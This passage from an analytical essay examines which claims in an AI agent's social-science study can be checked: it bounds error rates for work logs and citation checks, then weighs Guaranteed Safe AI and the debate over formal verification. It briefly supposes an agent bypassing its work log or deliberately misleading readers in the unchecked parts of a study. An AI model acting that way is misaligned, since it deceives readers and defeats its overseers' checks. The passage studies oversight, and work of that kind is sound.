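| The agent reported every analysis it ran | A complete log of its work | Yes, if the agent can't bypass the log |
| The cited papers support the statements that cite them | A named panel's reading of the papers | Yes, relative to the panel |
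| The literature supports a modelling assumption | The panel and an agreed rule for counting papers | Yes, relative to the panel and the rule |
| Immigration lowers support for the welfare state | Nothing, until someone fixes the data, the measures and the rule for a verdict | Only for the narrower claim that results |
| Governments should admit fewer immigrants | No agreed standard | No |

Suppose the checks on the first four parts each have soundness and completeness errors of at most 1%. If any of these parts is faulty, the study passes all four checks with probability at most 1%, because the faulty part has to pass its own check. If all four are correct, the study fails at least one check with probability at most 4%.

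These bounds cover much of what a reviewer would want to check, including the hidden search for a surprising subgroup. But a study can pass all four checks and still be misleading if, for example, the agent chose a poor measure of support for the welfare state. An agent trying to mislead its readers has a strong incentive to do so in the parts without a bound.

### Can safety itself have a formal specification?

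*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that use a safety specification to define which effects of an AI system are acceptable, instead of which answers are correct. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

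This approach doesn't need a complete definition of good behaviour. A proof that an agent never writes outside its own folder is useful even if no one can define good social science. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such methods among its research directions, but also gives an example of their limits. A physicist who has discovered an algorithm for steering a rocket can usually write it as a program, but can't write down the algorithm they use to recognise their own mother.

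Critics doubt that the approach can cover the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need very accurate data about the state of the world. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would write a specification that forbids a system from exploiting human psychology. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified versions of a system's task of verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

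Proponents reply that they don't need a general method. One of them, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, writes that developers should design systems whose safety they can verify, rather than try to verify arbitrary software. This is a good answer to the argument from NP-completeness, which concerns the hardest cases. It doesn't answer the objection about psychology, because developers can't design the people who use their software.

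The two sides disagree less about ordinary software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce formally verified programs, but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks that much of the plan is unachievable but that AI could make software much more secure.

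A proof could cover the software that confines the agent writing the immigration study. For example, it could show that survey records leave the data centre only through a channel the developers control. Engineers can describe that property exactly because it concerns how data moves inside a computer system. But whether the finished paper misleads its readers depends on what they already believe and how they interpret it, and nobody has a mathematical model of that.
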